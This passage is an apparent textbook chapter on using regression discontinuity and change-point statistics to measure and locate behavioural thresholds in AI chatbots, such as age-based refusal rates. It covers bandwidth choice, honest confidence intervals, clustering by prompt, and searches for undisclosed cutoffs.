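When x can take any value, it is easy to test values that are closer together. Yang and Zhang's instruction could ask for "1" with a probability of 49.9 or 49.99 percent, to see whether the step is still there that close to one half. With only 25 attempts at each value, an observed success rate of about one half is compatible with a true rate from roughly 32 to 68 percent. Pooling attempts over a wide range of x adds precision, but it can make a steep slope look like a jump.

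The number of disks in a puzzle can't take values between seven and eight, so the auditor needs another running variable, such as the number of moves left. Starting an eight-disk puzzle from successive positions along its shortest solution gives versions with 255 moves left, 254, 253 and so on. A partly solved puzzle may be less familiar to the model than one in the standard starting position, so the auditor should first check that the two kinds of puzzle are about equally hard when they need the same number of moves.

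## How is a jump measured, and how wide should the window be?

Suppose the auditor of the margarita chatbot suspects a threshold at age 21 and has a set of requests, each with a stated age and either a refusal or a recipe. The usual way to estimate the jump is the *local linear estimator*, which fits one straight line to the nearby data on each side of the threshold. The estimated jump is the gap between the two lines at age 21.

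### Fitting the two lines

With c for the suspected threshold, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a bandwidth h and drop every observation that lies more than h from c.
2. Weight the remaining observations with a *kernel*, a rule that sets how much each one counts. The usual triangular kernel gives an observation at x the weight 1 − |x − c|/h. An observation at c counts fully, one halfway to the edge of the window counts half, and one at the edge counts for nothing.
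3. Using only the observations at or above c, find the line a₊ + b₊(x − c) with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. The intercept a₊ is the height of this line at c.
4. Do the same with the observations below c to get a₋.
5. Subtract. The estimated jump is a₊ − a₋.

If the auditor records a refusal as 1 and a recipe as 0, the two intercepts are the estimated refusal rates just above and just below 21.

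Cattaneo and colleagues work through these steps with the Turkish mayoral elections, where x is the Islamic party's margin of victory and c is zero. Using a bandwidth of 20 percentage points and equal weights, they estimate from the fitted lines that 15.55 percent of young women finished high school where the party barely won and 12.62 percent where it barely lost. The estimated jump is 2.93 points, or 2.94 with triangular weights.

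Lines do better than plain averages because the difference between two averages includes the slope as well as the jump. Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate falls steadily by 20 points for each year of user age, with no jump. Within a year of age 21, the average user on the older side is a year older than the average user on the younger side, so the average refusal rates differ by 20 points. Lines fitted to each side meet at 21, correctly giving a jump of zero. Curved fits could remove more of the bias, but they are noisier. In the Turkish data, replacing the lines with quadratic curves in the same window raises the standard error of the jump from 1.34 to 1.92 points.

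### Bias against noise

A straight line can't follow a curved response, and the resulting error grows quickly as the window widens. Suppose the data are evenly spread and equally weighted, and the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, never exceeds M in absolute value on either side of c. Fitting straight lines then biases the estimated jump by at most M·h²/6, where h is the bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth cuts this maximum bias to a quarter, but it also halves the number of observations, which raises the standard error by about 40 percent.

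AI systems can have several thresholds, and a window that reaches a second one causes a worse error. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90 percent of requests from users under 18 and 50 percent from everyone else, so its refusal rate doesn't change at 21. An auditor who tests for a jump at 21 with a six-year window on each side fits the left-hand line to ages 15 to 21. The refusal rate is 90 percent for the first half of that range and 50 percent for the second. With equal weights, the line slopes down to 40 percent at 21, and the auditor finds a 10-point rise that does not exist. A three-year window avoids this error because it excludes users under 18.

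The tradeoff between bias and noise is mainly a problem with logs, where the auditor can't control how many users are near 21. An auditor who sets x can give every request a stated age within a few days of 21, which keeps the window narrow without discarding data.

Gelman and Imbens (2019), in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, argue against fitting all the logged data on each side of the cutoff with one high-degree polynomial, often of the fourth or fifth degree. They argue that this gives noisy estimates, answers that change with the degree of the polynomial, and confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. Such curves fit well overall but badly at their ends, and the estimated jump is the gap between the two curves where they end at the cutoff. Observations far from the cutoff can also have a large influence on the estimate.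 A second threshold in a chatbot's behavior would make the estimate worse, because a polynomial oscillates when it is fitted to a step.

A local fit reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. In *Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity*, a reply published in January 2026, Gelman and Imbens (2025) accept a critic's demonstration that local linear and quadratic fits can also produce significant jumps where there is no effect. They suggest choosing the weights directly to minimize the worst possible bias.

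### Rules for choosing the bandwidth

Imbens and Kalyanaraman (2012), in *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for the Regression Discontinuity Estimator*, looked for the window that minimizes the expected squared error of the estimated jump, which is the squared bias plus the variance. The 2009 working paper by Imbens and Kalyanaraman gives this formula for the triangular kernel:

h = 3.4375 · [ (2σ²/f) / ((m″₊ − m″₋)² + r) ]^(1/5) · N^(−1/5)

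Here σ² is the variance of the outcome near c, f is the density of observations there, N is the sample size, and m″₊ and m″₋ are the estimated second derivatives of the response curve just above and just below c. The window is wider when outcomes are noisier and narrower when the two curvatures differ more. It shrinks slowly as N grows, so halving it takes 32 times as many observations. The term r grows with the uncertainty in the two curvature estimates and keeps the window from becoming enormous when those estimates are nearly equal.

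That safeguard matters a good deal in audits, where the suspected threshold may not exist. If there is no threshold and the response curve is smooth, its curvature is the same on both sides of c, so the true difference in curvature is zero and only r limits the window. Imbens and Kalyanaraman show that the estimate still converges on the right answer in this case, but the error shrinks more slowly, as N^(−12/35) instead of N^(−2/5).

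Choosing the window that minimizes squared error leaves some bias in the estimate in return for less noise, so the usual 95 percent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is centered on a biased estimate. The analyst can shrink the window until the bias is negligible, but there is no clear rule for how far. Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2014) proposed an alternative called *robust bias correction*. The analyst estimates the curvature with a higher-order fit, subtracts the bias implied by that curvature, and widens the interval because the correction is itself uncertain.

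For the Turkish data, Cattaneo and colleagues report that the rule gives a bandwidth of 17.2 points, which keeps 795 of the 2,629 municipalities. The estimated jump is 3.02 points. The usual interval, from 0.22 to 5.82, excludes zero, but the robust interval, from −0.31 to 6.28, includes it. Without the safeguard term, the bandwidth roughly doubles to 35 points, and the robust interval, now from 0.60 to 6.10, excludes zero. The estimate hardly changes, but the conclusion about whether there is an effect depends on whether that term is included. Analysts who care most about the interval can choose a somewhat narrower window that minimizes the error in its coverage. Locating an undisclosed threshold also requires a narrower window.

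A third approach assumes a limit on curvature instead of estimating it. The analyst states a value M that the second derivative never exceeds on either side of c, works out the largest bias this allows, and widens the interval to cover it. Statisticians call such an interval *honest* because, in large samples, it contains the true jump at least 95 percent of the time for every curve that satisfies the limit. *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) shows that, in the most common case, if the window minimizes the worst-case squared error, the analyst need only replace the critical value 1.96 with 2.18.

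*Honest inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, the manual for the RDHonest software, includes an example that estimates how much a narrow Democratic win in a US House election raises the party's share of the vote in the next election. With M = 0.1 and a bandwidth of 8 points, the estimated jump is 5.87 points, with a standard error of 1.35. The bias can't exceed 0.67 points, and the honest interval runs from 2.93 to 8.81. Once M is fixed, the software can also choose the bandwidth that minimizes either the worst-case squared error or the length of the interval. In this example, the two criteria give nearly the same bandwidth, 8.8 and 9.1 points.

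M is hard to choose. The data can show that a proposed value is too small, but without further assumptions they can't show that it is large enough, because the curve may bend sharply between observations. An honest interval also can't be shortened when the curve turns out to be smooth. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) traces this limitation to results from the 1990s and 2000s. RDHonest's rule of thumb fits a fourth-degree polynomial to each side and uses its greatest curvature as M. This requires the extra assumption that the curve bends no more sharply near c than the polynomial does anywhere.

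Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, suggest a more intuitive way to set the limit, which they call K. If the curve could stray at most S from a straight line joining the ends of any stretch one unit long, then K = 8S. An auditor who believes that refusal rates between two birthdays stay within 2 points of such a line would set K to 16 points per year squared. Economists can often defend such a belief from knowledge of schools or labor markets, but nobody knows comparably well how smoothly a language model's refusals vary with age. Yang and Zhang found a near-vertical step in Gemini's random choices, which is a reason not to assume much. Kolesár and Rothe advise reporting results for several values of K, and auditors have even more reason than economists to do so.

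### Judging by eye

Most studies also group the data into bins along x and graph the average outcome for each bin. Korting, Lieberman and colleagues (2021) tested how well people read these graphs in *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*. They generated artificial data modeled on 11 published economics papers, with either a jump of known size or no jump at the cutoff, and asked people whether they saw a jump there.

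When there was no jump, non-experts reported one in about 5 percent of graphs with many small bins and in 20 to 25 percent of graphs with a few large ones. Fitted lines had a less predictable effect, and with small bins they produced false positive rates of 17.5 percent in one round and 5.2 percent in another. Most of the experts, recruited from economics seminars and research networks, said they preferred small bins, usually with fitted lines. Korting and colleagues recommend small bins without fitted lines.

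They then compared 95 experts who had seen graphs of that kind with formal tests on the same data.

| Method | False positives |
|---|---|
| Imbens and Kalyanaraman bandwidth, usual interval | 22.6% |
| Robust bias correction | 12.5% |
| Experts by eye | 8% |
| Honest interval | 6% |
| Imbens and Kalyanaraman test and expert must agree | 2.6% |

The figure for robust bias correction may be high by chance, since a larger simulation gave 7.0 percent. Robust bias correction and the Imbens and Kalyanaraman method also missed fewer real jumps than the experts did. The experts were worse than the formal methods at estimating the size of a jump, but the two groups saw false jumps in mostly different graphs, so requiring them to agree removed most false positives.

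None of these data came from AI systems, but the advice about bins should apply to them too, because a large bin can hide a steep slope just as a wide window can. The error rates apply only if the auditor has named the suspected threshold in advance instead of searching the whole graph for a jump.

### Yes-or-no answers

A refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate. Imbens and Kalyanaraman use a single variance for both sides of the cutoff because the two variances seldom differ much in economic data. If a chatbot refuses half of the requests on one side and 2 percent on the other, the variances differ by a factor of almost 13. The difference doesn't bias the estimated jump, but the bandwidth is no longer optimal, and the auditor should calculate the standard error separately for each side.

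Rates near 0 or 100 percent cause two further problems. A fitted straight line can give an impossible refusal rate, such as 104 percent. And if all 200 requests on one side get the same answer, the usual formula gives that side a standard error of zero, as though the rate were known exactly. But 200 recipes and no refusals are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 1.5 percent, so the auditor should use an exact binomial calculation.

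### Whole-number running variables

Many inputs to AI systems are whole numbers, such as the number of earlier messages in a conversation or an age in years. The window then can't be narrower than one unit, and the line fitted below the threshold has to extend from the last value below the threshold to the threshold itself.

Economists used to deal with this by clustering, which means calculating standard errors as if people with the same value of x shared a random error. Kolesár and Rothe tested this by drawing thousands of random samples of working men from American wage data and looking for a jump in wages at age 40, where the full data show none. With quadratic fits and a window of five years on each side, 95 percent intervals with clustering by age contained zero only about 60 percent of the time, while ordinary intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time. Clustering usually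 made the intervals too short because the window contained few distinct ages. Neither method worked when the window was so wide that straight lines fitted badly. With 10,000 men aged 16 to 64, both kinds of interval almost always missed zero.

They recommend a narrower window or an honest interval, which is also valid when the data take only whole-number values. For example, suppose a chatbot receives ages in whole years and refuses 94 percent of requests at 19, 92 percent at 20 and 12 percent at 21. A line through the first two points reaches 90 percent at 21, so the estimated jump is a fall of 78 points. With the curvature limit of 16 points per year squared, the curve could reach anywhere from 74 to 106 percent at 21, but a refusal rate cannot exceed 100 percent. The jump is therefore a fall of between 62 and 88 points, before allowing for sampling noise.

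With this method, the interval for a smaller jump might include zero. Kolesár and Rothe reanalyzed a British reform that raised the school-leaving age for people who turned 14 in 1947 or later. As they raised K from 0.004 to 0.2, the honest interval for the effect on log earnings became more than four times as long, and it included zero at every value of K.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

Auditors often send the same prompt many times because the replies vary. Ten replies to one prompt are not worth as much as single replies to ten different prompts, since a wording that provokes one refusal will tend to provoke more. If r is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, the variance of the average is

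1 + (r − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent prompts. Take 200 replies on each side of the threshold, with refusal rates near one half. If they come from 200 different prompts, the standard error of the difference is 5 points. If they come from 20 prompts on each side, repeated ten times, and ρ is 0.5, it is about 12 points. At temperature 0, where the ten replies are normally identical, it is 16.

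Here the right remedy is to cluster by prompt, not by value of x. Kolesár and Rothe make the same distinction for surveys, where a researcher who samples schools and then students within them should cluster by school. An auditor who picks prompts and then samples replies collects data in the same way, though Kolesár and Rothe's evidence isn't about language models.

Better still, the auditor can send each prompt on both sides of the threshold, calculate the change in its refusal rate, and base the standard error on how much these changes vary among prompts. This cancels differences in how often prompts are refused overall, but not differences in how much their refusal rates change with age. If the refusal rate falls by 100 percentage points for ten prompts and not at all for the other ten, the average fall is 50 points with a standard error of about 11, however often the auditor repeats each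 prompt. More repetitions give a more precise result for those 20 prompts, but a more precise result for requests of that kind in general requires more prompts.

### A jump or a steep slope?

The hardest case for an auditor is a response curve that is continuous but very steep. A convenient model is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(x − c)/s)), which rises from 0 to 1 around c without a jump. For refusals that fall with age, the curve is flipped upside down. The scale s sets the steepness, and the curve rises from 10 to 90 percent over an interval of x about 4.4s wide.

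If the auditor compares the average outcome within h above c with the average within h below it, and the values of x are evenly spread, the difference is

(2s/h) · ln((1 + e^(h/s))/2) − 1

The table gives this difference in percentage points, along with the jump that two equally weighted straight lines would show. The true jump is always zero.

| Window on each side | Difference in averages | Local linear estimate |
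|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 2 | 0 |
| s | 24 | 1 |
| 3s | 57 | 12 |
| 10s | 86 | 54 |

Suppose s is a tenth of a year, so most of the change happens over about five months around the twenty-first birthday. With a window of one year on each side, the averages differ by 86 points and the lines show a jump of 54. With 200 independent prompts on each side, the standard error is at most about 5 points for the averages and roughly twice that for the lines, so either method would give a large and highly significant jump that isn't there. In a window of five weeks, the lines show almost no jump, but the averages still differ by 24 points. In a window of four days, both false jumps are too small to distinguish from noise.

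An honest interval doesn't solve this problem if the limit on curvature is wrong. The second derivative of this logistic curve reaches about 960 points per year squared, 60 times the limit of 16 in the earlier example, so an auditor who assumed that limit would have ruled out the true curve.

A narrow window can therefore distinguish a jump from this particular slope. In the four-day window, a real jump of 84 points would still be 84 points, while the slope produces a difference of only about 2. But there is always a steeper slope that would look like a jump even in that window. In *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, Bertanha and Moreira (2016) prove more generally that continuous curves can come as close as we like to any curve with a jump. If the slope has no upper limit, the tests in common use are no more likely to detect a real jump than they are, in the worst case, to report a false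 one. For some curves, any method whose confidence intervals have a finite average length can also produce intervals that fail to contain the true jump almost every time. The problem also appeared in their simulations, which were based on whether a party won or lost American elections. The standard test reported false effects too often, and after they corrected for that, it detected very few real ones.

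The impossibility disappears if the slope has a known upper limit, or if the analyst asks a different question. Bertanha and Moreira note that data can refute the hypothesis that a curve never changes faster than some stated rate. This suits an audit, which can test whether refusals ever fall by more than 50 points in a day, even though finite data alone can't establish whether there is a jump at 21.

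Auditors should therefore report the width of the transition instead of declaring a jump. Suppose that the margarita chatbot refuses 188 of 200 independent requests when the stated age is one day short of 21, and 20 of 200 when it is exactly 21. The refusal rate falls by 84 percentage points in one day, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 79 to 89. If the system counts ages in days, the auditor cannot measure a narrower transition. For a continuous input such as a classifier's score, the auditor can keep narrowing the gap until any remaining slope is so steep that its difference from a jump doesn't matter to users.

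A useful way to compare gradual changes across systems is by width, the distance over which the curve covers the middle 80 percent of its change. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the share of questions that GPT-4o declined fell from about 73 to 27 percent as its confidence rose by 40 points. A logistic curve through those values has a width of 88 points, most of the scale from 0 to 100. In Yang and Zhang's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 percent of calls when the requested share was 45 percent. A logistic curve through that value, centered on 50 percent, is about 6 points wide.

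Pooling prompts can also produce a wide transition. Suppose ten wordings of the margarita request each have a sharp threshold, but at ages scattered from 18 to 24. The pooled refusal rate then falls in small steps over six years, which can easily be mistaken for a gradual decline. The auditor should estimate the width for individual prompts as well as for the pooled data, because a user who sends one of those requests is subject to that prompt's sharp threshold.

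## How is a threshold located when nobody has disclosed it?

An auditor who suspects a threshold at age 21 only has to measure the jump there. If nothing points to a particular age, the auditor has to search for the likeliest one and then check that the result isn't just noise. Economists faced this problem when they studied segregation. According to a theory from the early 1970s, once the minority share of a neighborhood passes a "tipping point", all the white residents leave. No rule sets the tipping point, and it can differ from city to city, so researchers have to find it in the data.

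Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping points in more than 100 American metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000. They compared census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people. The running variable was a tract's minority share at the start of a decade. The outcome was the change in its white population over that decade, as a percentage of the tract's initial population.

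"Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation" estimated each city's tipping point in two ways. The first method tried minority shares up to 50 percent as possible breaks. For each break, it fitted one average white population growth rate to the tracts below it and another to the tracts above it, then kept the break that explained the most variation in growth. The second method smoothed the data and looked for the minority share at which a tract's white population grew at the city's average rate. For Chicago in the 1970s, both methods put the tipping point at a minority share of about 5 percent. White populations grew in tracts just below that share and shrank substantially in tracts just above it. Across all the cities, the two estimates were within one percentage point of each other only about a third of the time.

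Neither search can show that a tipping point exists. The first always returns a break, even if the response curve is a straight slope. With evenly spread data and no noise, it would put the break in the middle of the slope, and the averages on either side would explain 75 percent of the variation. The second returns a point wherever a curve drops below the average. Card and colleagues therefore ran both searches on a random two thirds of the tracts in each city and measured the jump in the remaining third.

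In those held-out tracts, white population growth dropped at the estimated tipping points by about 12 percentage points in the 1970s, 14 in the 1980s and 7 in the 1990s. These figures come from fourth-degree polynomials, which Gelman and Imbens later warned against, but fitting separate quadratic curves on each side of the tipping point gave very similar results. The second step is necessary because the searches can return a candidate even when the held-out tracts show no jump. This happened for Pittsburgh in the 1980s, where the curve in the held-out tracts was a smooth V.

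### False alarms from searching

A search picks the point where noise most exaggerates the jump. If the analyst then tests for a jump there with the same data, that noise makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An ordinary test is valid on held-out data, because the noise in that data is unrelated to the choice of point.

Suppose a chatbot treats all ages alike and an auditor tests 100 ages, each with its own data, at the usual 5 percent level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent, and the auditor will get five on average. The last column of the table shows how many standard errors from zero an estimate must be to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

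| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Standard errors required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.80 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.47 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 4.05 |

Tests at neighboring ages share most of their data, so scanning 3,000 ages involves far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If each test uses 30 days of data on either side, the nine years from 16 to 25 contain about 55 windows that do not overlap. Tests in those windows are independent, and 55 of them are enough for a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

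Reese (2024) proposes a simple search of this kind in *Estimating Unknown Cut-points in Regression Discontinuity and Kink Designs*. The search divides the running variable into quantiles, tests each boundary with the Imbens and Kalyanaraman method, and keeps the candidate with the largest and most significant effect. This is easy to run, but the selected candidate's ordinary significance level overstates the evidence unless the analyst accounts for all the candidates tested. In the tests by Korting and colleagues, the usual interval with the Imbens and Kalyanaraman bandwidth gave false positives 22.6 percent of the time at a single known cutoff. With ten independent candidates, that rate would produce at least one false positive 92 percent of the time.

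The auditor can either require stronger evidence, as in the table, or test the strongest candidate on new data. With 100 independent tests, the auditor needs about 2.4 times as many observations per test to meet the stricter standard and keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a given jump. The stricter standard hardly matters for a very large jump. If the margarita chatbot's refusal rate falls from 94 to 10 percent, the estimated jump is more than 15 standard errors from zero with 50 independent requests on each side of the threshold.

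New data are usually the better choice in an experiment. Card and colleagues had a fixed number of tracts, so every tract they used in the search was one fewer for the test. An auditor with access to the chatbot can search with a first batch of requests and then send a second batch with stated ages just below and just above the winning candidate. (Choosing the search requests themselves as results arrive is a different method, with its own rules for stopping.)

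Fresh data do not prevent a steep slope from being mistaken for a threshold, because the slope is present in both batches. Card and colleagues acknowledge that their curves may be very steep rather than discontinuous, for example if tipping points vary among a city's neighborhoods. They count such a pattern as tipping.

### One test for a jump anywhere

An analyst can also avoid the problem of many tests by asking first whether the curve jumps anywhere at all. Porter and Yu (2015), in *Regression discontinuity designs with unknown discontinuity points*, built a single test for this. It works with the errors that remain after fitting a curve that has no jump:

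1. Fit one smooth curve to all the data, predicting each outcome from its neighbors and leaving out the outcome itself.
2. Subtract the predictions from the outcomes to get the residuals, e.
3. For each pair of observations that lie close together, multiply the two residuals. Add up the products, with more weight on closer pairs.

Apart from a scaling factor, the result is

I = Σ K((xᵢ − xⱼ)/h) · eᵢ · eⱼ

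where K is the kernel and the sum runs over all pairs of different observations in the search range. If the true curve is smooth, the residuals are mostly noise, and positive and negative products cancel. If refusals drop suddenly at 21, the smooth curve cuts the corner. Its predictions are too low just below 21 and too high just above, so neighboring residuals on each side tend to have the same sign and their products are positive. Pairs that straddle the threshold give negative products, but there are few of them if h is much smaller than the bandwidth of the smooth curve, as Porter and Yu require.

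A kink leaves a pattern similar to a jump's, but weaker. To test for jumps alone, the analyst uses a narrower bandwidth for the smooth curve, so that the curve can follow a kink but not a jump. With a wider bandwidth, the same formula detects kinks.

In theory, the statistic I divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a normal distribution when there is no jump. The match is poor in samples of realistic size, so Porter and Yu use a *wild bootstrap*, which creates artificial datasets without a jump. It keeps every x and every point on the smooth curve, but multiplies each residual by a random number, either −0.62 (with probability 72 percent) or 1.62 (28 percent). These values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the artificial noise is as large as the original noise in each part of the curve. The analyst computes the statistic for each artificial dataset and reports a jump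 if the real statistic exceeds 95 percent of the artificial ones.

A more obvious test would check whether the largest estimated jump at any point is too large to be due to chance. Porter and Yu point out that in earlier simulations this test gave far more false positives than it should have. Nobody had shown that the wild bootstrap would correct this problem.

### Choosing the location

If the test finds a jump, Porter and Yu estimate its size at every candidate point with local fits, as in the previous section. They choose the point where the squared estimate is largest, so that rises and falls are treated alike. They leave out the lowest and highest 15 percent of observations, where one side would have too little data. The estimate at the chosen point, before squaring, is their estimate of the jump's size.

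The location error is of order 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so four times as much data cuts it by about three quarters. The error in the jump's size shrinks only as n^(−2/5) with the best bandwidth, so the same increase in data cuts it by about 43 percent. Location is easier to estimate because a misplaced threshold puts observations on the wrong side. If the jump has size a, each misplaced observation worsens the fit by a² on average. The estimator picks a wrong location only if noise outweighs this loss. For a single observation, the noise must exceed half the jump, toward the level on the other side. The estimator is therefore usually wrong by only a few observations. With 3,000 requests spread evenly over a nine-year age range, neighboring requests are about a day apart, so the error is usually only a few days.

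Data can at best narrow the location to the gap between two neighboring observations, because every threshold within that gap fits the data equally well. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models*, a 2026 paper on the theory of curves with jumps, makes the same point and mentions the midpoint as one possible choice. An auditor should report both ends of the gap.

The 1/n result requires, among other conditions, that the kernel give positive weight to observations at the candidate point, as the triangular kernel does. Some older estimators gave no weight to those observations, which are the best evidence about the threshold's location. Their error is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of observations in the window.

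Several jumps can be located only if they are well separated. Porter and Yu find the largest first, exclude everything within two bandwidths of it, and search the rest. Suppose a chatbot has thresholds at 18 and 21, and the larger jump is at 21. With a bandwidth of two years, the excluded region runs from 17 to 25, so the search misses the threshold at 18. With a bandwidth of six months, the region runs only from 20 to 22, and the threshold at 18 can still be found. If the number of jumps is unknown, the analyst can repeat the test after finding each one, but this tends to find too many because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

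Porter and Yu recommend a smaller bandwidth for finding the location than for measuring the jump, because a little bias harms the location estimate more than a little noise does. They suggest choosing the location bandwidth by cross-validation, which tries several widths and keeps the one whose smooth curve best predicts left-out observations. If the true curve contains a jump, this bandwidth shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations, while the best bandwidth for measuring the jump shrinks as n^(−1/5). With 100 times as much data, the first falls to a tenth of its original width and the second to about 40 percent.

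Their simulations support this advice. Each simulated dataset had 500 observations, about 100 of them in the search range, and came from one of four curves. One curve was smooth, one had a kink, and two had a jump of 1, one of them with a change of slope as well. With suitably narrow bandwidths, the bootstrap test's false positive rate was close to the intended 5 percent, and the normal approximation did worse. The error in the threshold's location was much smaller than the error in the jump's size. Not knowing the threshold added almost nothing to the error in the jump's size when the best bandwidth for location was used, but added a good deal when the bandwidth was badly chosen.

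These were easy cases because the jump was five times the noise's standard deviation of 0.2. A fall in refusals from 65 to 35 percent is only about 0.6 standard deviations of a single reply. Porter and Yu also ran only 100 simulations for each setting and used no data from AI systems.

### Why refusals fall outside the theorem

Porter and Yu assume that the noise has a continuous distribution, which they say excludes yes-or-no outcomes such as refusals. Under this assumption, locations in different gaps between neighboring observations almost never tie for the best fit, so the best location lies in a single gap. With yes-or-no outcomes, ties are common. Suppose that eight replies, in order of age, are three refusals, a recipe, a refusal and three recipes. A threshold after the third reply leaves one exception (the later refusal), and a threshold after the fifth also leaves one (the early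 recipe), so the two fit equally well.

Auditors therefore can't cite the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes, the most common kind in their work, but such data can still be useful for finding thresholds. *On robust learning in the canonical change point problem* (2021) analyzes a model in which the probability of "yes" is constant on each side of a boundary. It proves that ordinary least squares recovers the two probabilities, with errors that shrink as 1/√n when the number of input variables is fixed.

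A threshold is much easier to locate when the jump in refusal rates is large. Suppose an auditor sends one request at each of many evenly spaced ages, the refusal rate is constant on each side of the threshold, and there is enough data to know both rates well. If the rates are 90 and 10 percent, the true location is the only best fit 64 percent of the time and ties for best another 15 percent. If the rates are 60 and 40 percent, it is the best fit or tied for best only 11 percent of the time, and the estimate can be off by dozens of observations. In either case, the auditor should report every location that fits about as well as the best one.

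An auditor could also record a more continuous outcome than refusal, such as the probability of refusal calculated from token probabilities. Porter and Yu also show how to combine two outcomes by maximizing the sum of their squared jumps. If one outcome has continuous noise and jumps at the same point as the other, only one location maximizes the sum. An auditor might pair refusals with reply length, which takes so many values that ties would be rare.

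### Searching yes-or-no data directly

Herlands, McFowland and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Local Regression Discontinuity Design Discovery*, designed a search that handles yes-or-no data from the start. They call it LoRD3. Their aim was to find undisclosed rules for giving a treatment, so it looks for jumps in who gets treated. An auditor would put refusals in the place of treatments. The search has five steps:

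1. Fit a smooth model to all the data, such as a low-degree polynomial that is too stiff to follow a jump.
2. For each observation, take its k nearest neighbors, for example the nearest 100.
3. Split this neighborhood in two at its central observation. With one running variable there is only one way to do this. With several, the dividing line can run in many directions, and the method tries one for each neighbor.
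4. For each split, compare two explanations of how the data depart from the smooth model. In one, the whole neighborhood departs from it by the same amount. In the other, each side departs by its own amount.
5. Score the split by the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, and keep the best split in each neighborhood.

For yes-or-no data, the departures are multipliers on the odds. If the smooth model gives a probability p(x) of refusal, the adjusted odds are

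odds(x) = β · p(x) / (1 − p(x))

with one β for the whole neighborhood in the first explanation and one for each side in the second. Suppose that the smooth model predicts 50 percent refusals around age 21, which means odds of 1. If the chatbot actually refuses 90 percent of requests just below 21 and 10 percent just above, the multipliers are 9 and 1/9. With 50 requests on each side, the score is about 37, so the data are e^37 times as probable under the second explanation.

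To account for testing thousands of splits, Herlands and colleagues generate artificial data from a model without a jump, run the entire search on them, and record the highest score. They repeat this many times and accept a score from the real data only if it exceeds 95 percent of the recorded scores. They then check whether observations bunch on one side of the split and whether other variables also jump there.

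After testing LoRD3 on simulated data, the researchers applied it to the records of 2,606 seventh-grade students, some of whom had received extra help in mathematics. The school gave help to students who scored below 215 on an earlier test. LoRD3 did not have this rule as an input, but it assigned high scores to possible cutoffs in a narrow strip around 215. The search also covered the students' ages, but the ten best splits all depended on the test score alone. Because the school's rule had no exceptions, the researchers made the task harder by reversing some of the treatment records at random. LoRD3 still located the cutoff closely when a moderate share of the records was wrong.

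A Canadian university put students on academic probation if their first-year grades fell below a cutoff. In data from 44,362 of its students, the yes-or-no version's best splits matched that cutoff better than those of the version that assumes normally distributed noise.

In another test, Herlands and colleagues used 2.2 million visits to American emergency departments from 2002 to 2009. The running variable was the patient's age, and the outcome was the percentage of patients with private insurance or, in a separate search, with no insurance. Earlier studies had found breaks at 19 and 23, the ages at which many young people lost coverage under their parents' plans. LoRD3 found breaks at 19 years and at 23 years and 3 months. It also found an unexplained break at 16 years and 10 months in both searches. For private insurance, it found a weaker break at 25 years and 4 months.

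The unexplained break may be real, but the randomization test cannot establish that, because its artificial data come from the fitted smooth model, here a third-degree polynomial. If the true curve bends more sharply than such a polynomial can, the real data will depart from the polynomial in ways the artificial data never do, and the search may flag a bend as a jump. An auditor could check by repeating the search with a more flexible curve and then sending new requests on both sides of the supposed break.

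LoRD3's closest relatives are *change-point methods*, which engineers and statisticians use to find abrupt changes in a series of measurements. They cut the series into segments so as to minimize

total cost = Σ (misfit within each segment) + (penalty for the number of segments)

The penalty keeps the method from adding segments to fit noise. A common shortcut, binary segmentation, makes the best single cut, then the best cut within each piece, and so on. Many of these methods treat the series as flat between changes, so a slope can lead to cuts where there is no jump. In the data on private insurance, binary segmentation placed breaks at ages 18, 19 years and 1 month, 22, and 26 years and 8 months, but missed the one at 23. Four other methods each placed a single break near 17. In simulations with one break, Herlands and colleagues found LoRD3 more accurate than all five methods when the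 jump was large, but no better than binary segmentation when it was small.

AI researchers have applied change-point methods mostly to training, with the training step as the running variable. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks the probabilities a model assigns to correct and incorrect sentences at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model in training), and uses standard change-point software to find the checkpoint where the two sets of probabilities begin to separate. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes the same kind of search for any measured behavior, so that researchers know which two versions of a model to compare. The methods would work equally well with a user's age in place of the training step, provided that the refusal rate is roughly constant between thresholds.

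### An interval for the location

The methods so far estimate a single best location, which analysts usually then treat as exact. Kowalska, van de Wiel and van der Pas (2024), in *Bayesian regression discontinuity design with unknown cutoff*, treat the location as uncertain throughout. The analyst starts with a range of possible cutoffs, often all considered equally likely. Their method, LoTTA, combines this range with the data to calculate a probability for each cutoff and, from these probabilities, an interval for the location.

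LoTTA was built for fuzzy designs and fits two curves at once. The first is the probability of treatment, which consists of two connected straight lines on each side of the cutoff. This curve cannot switch between rising and falling, and it must jump at the cutoff by at least a minimum, normally 20 percentage points. The second curve is the outcome, which is a straight line near the cutoff and a more flexible curve farther away. Both curves share one cutoff, so a jump in either helps to locate it.

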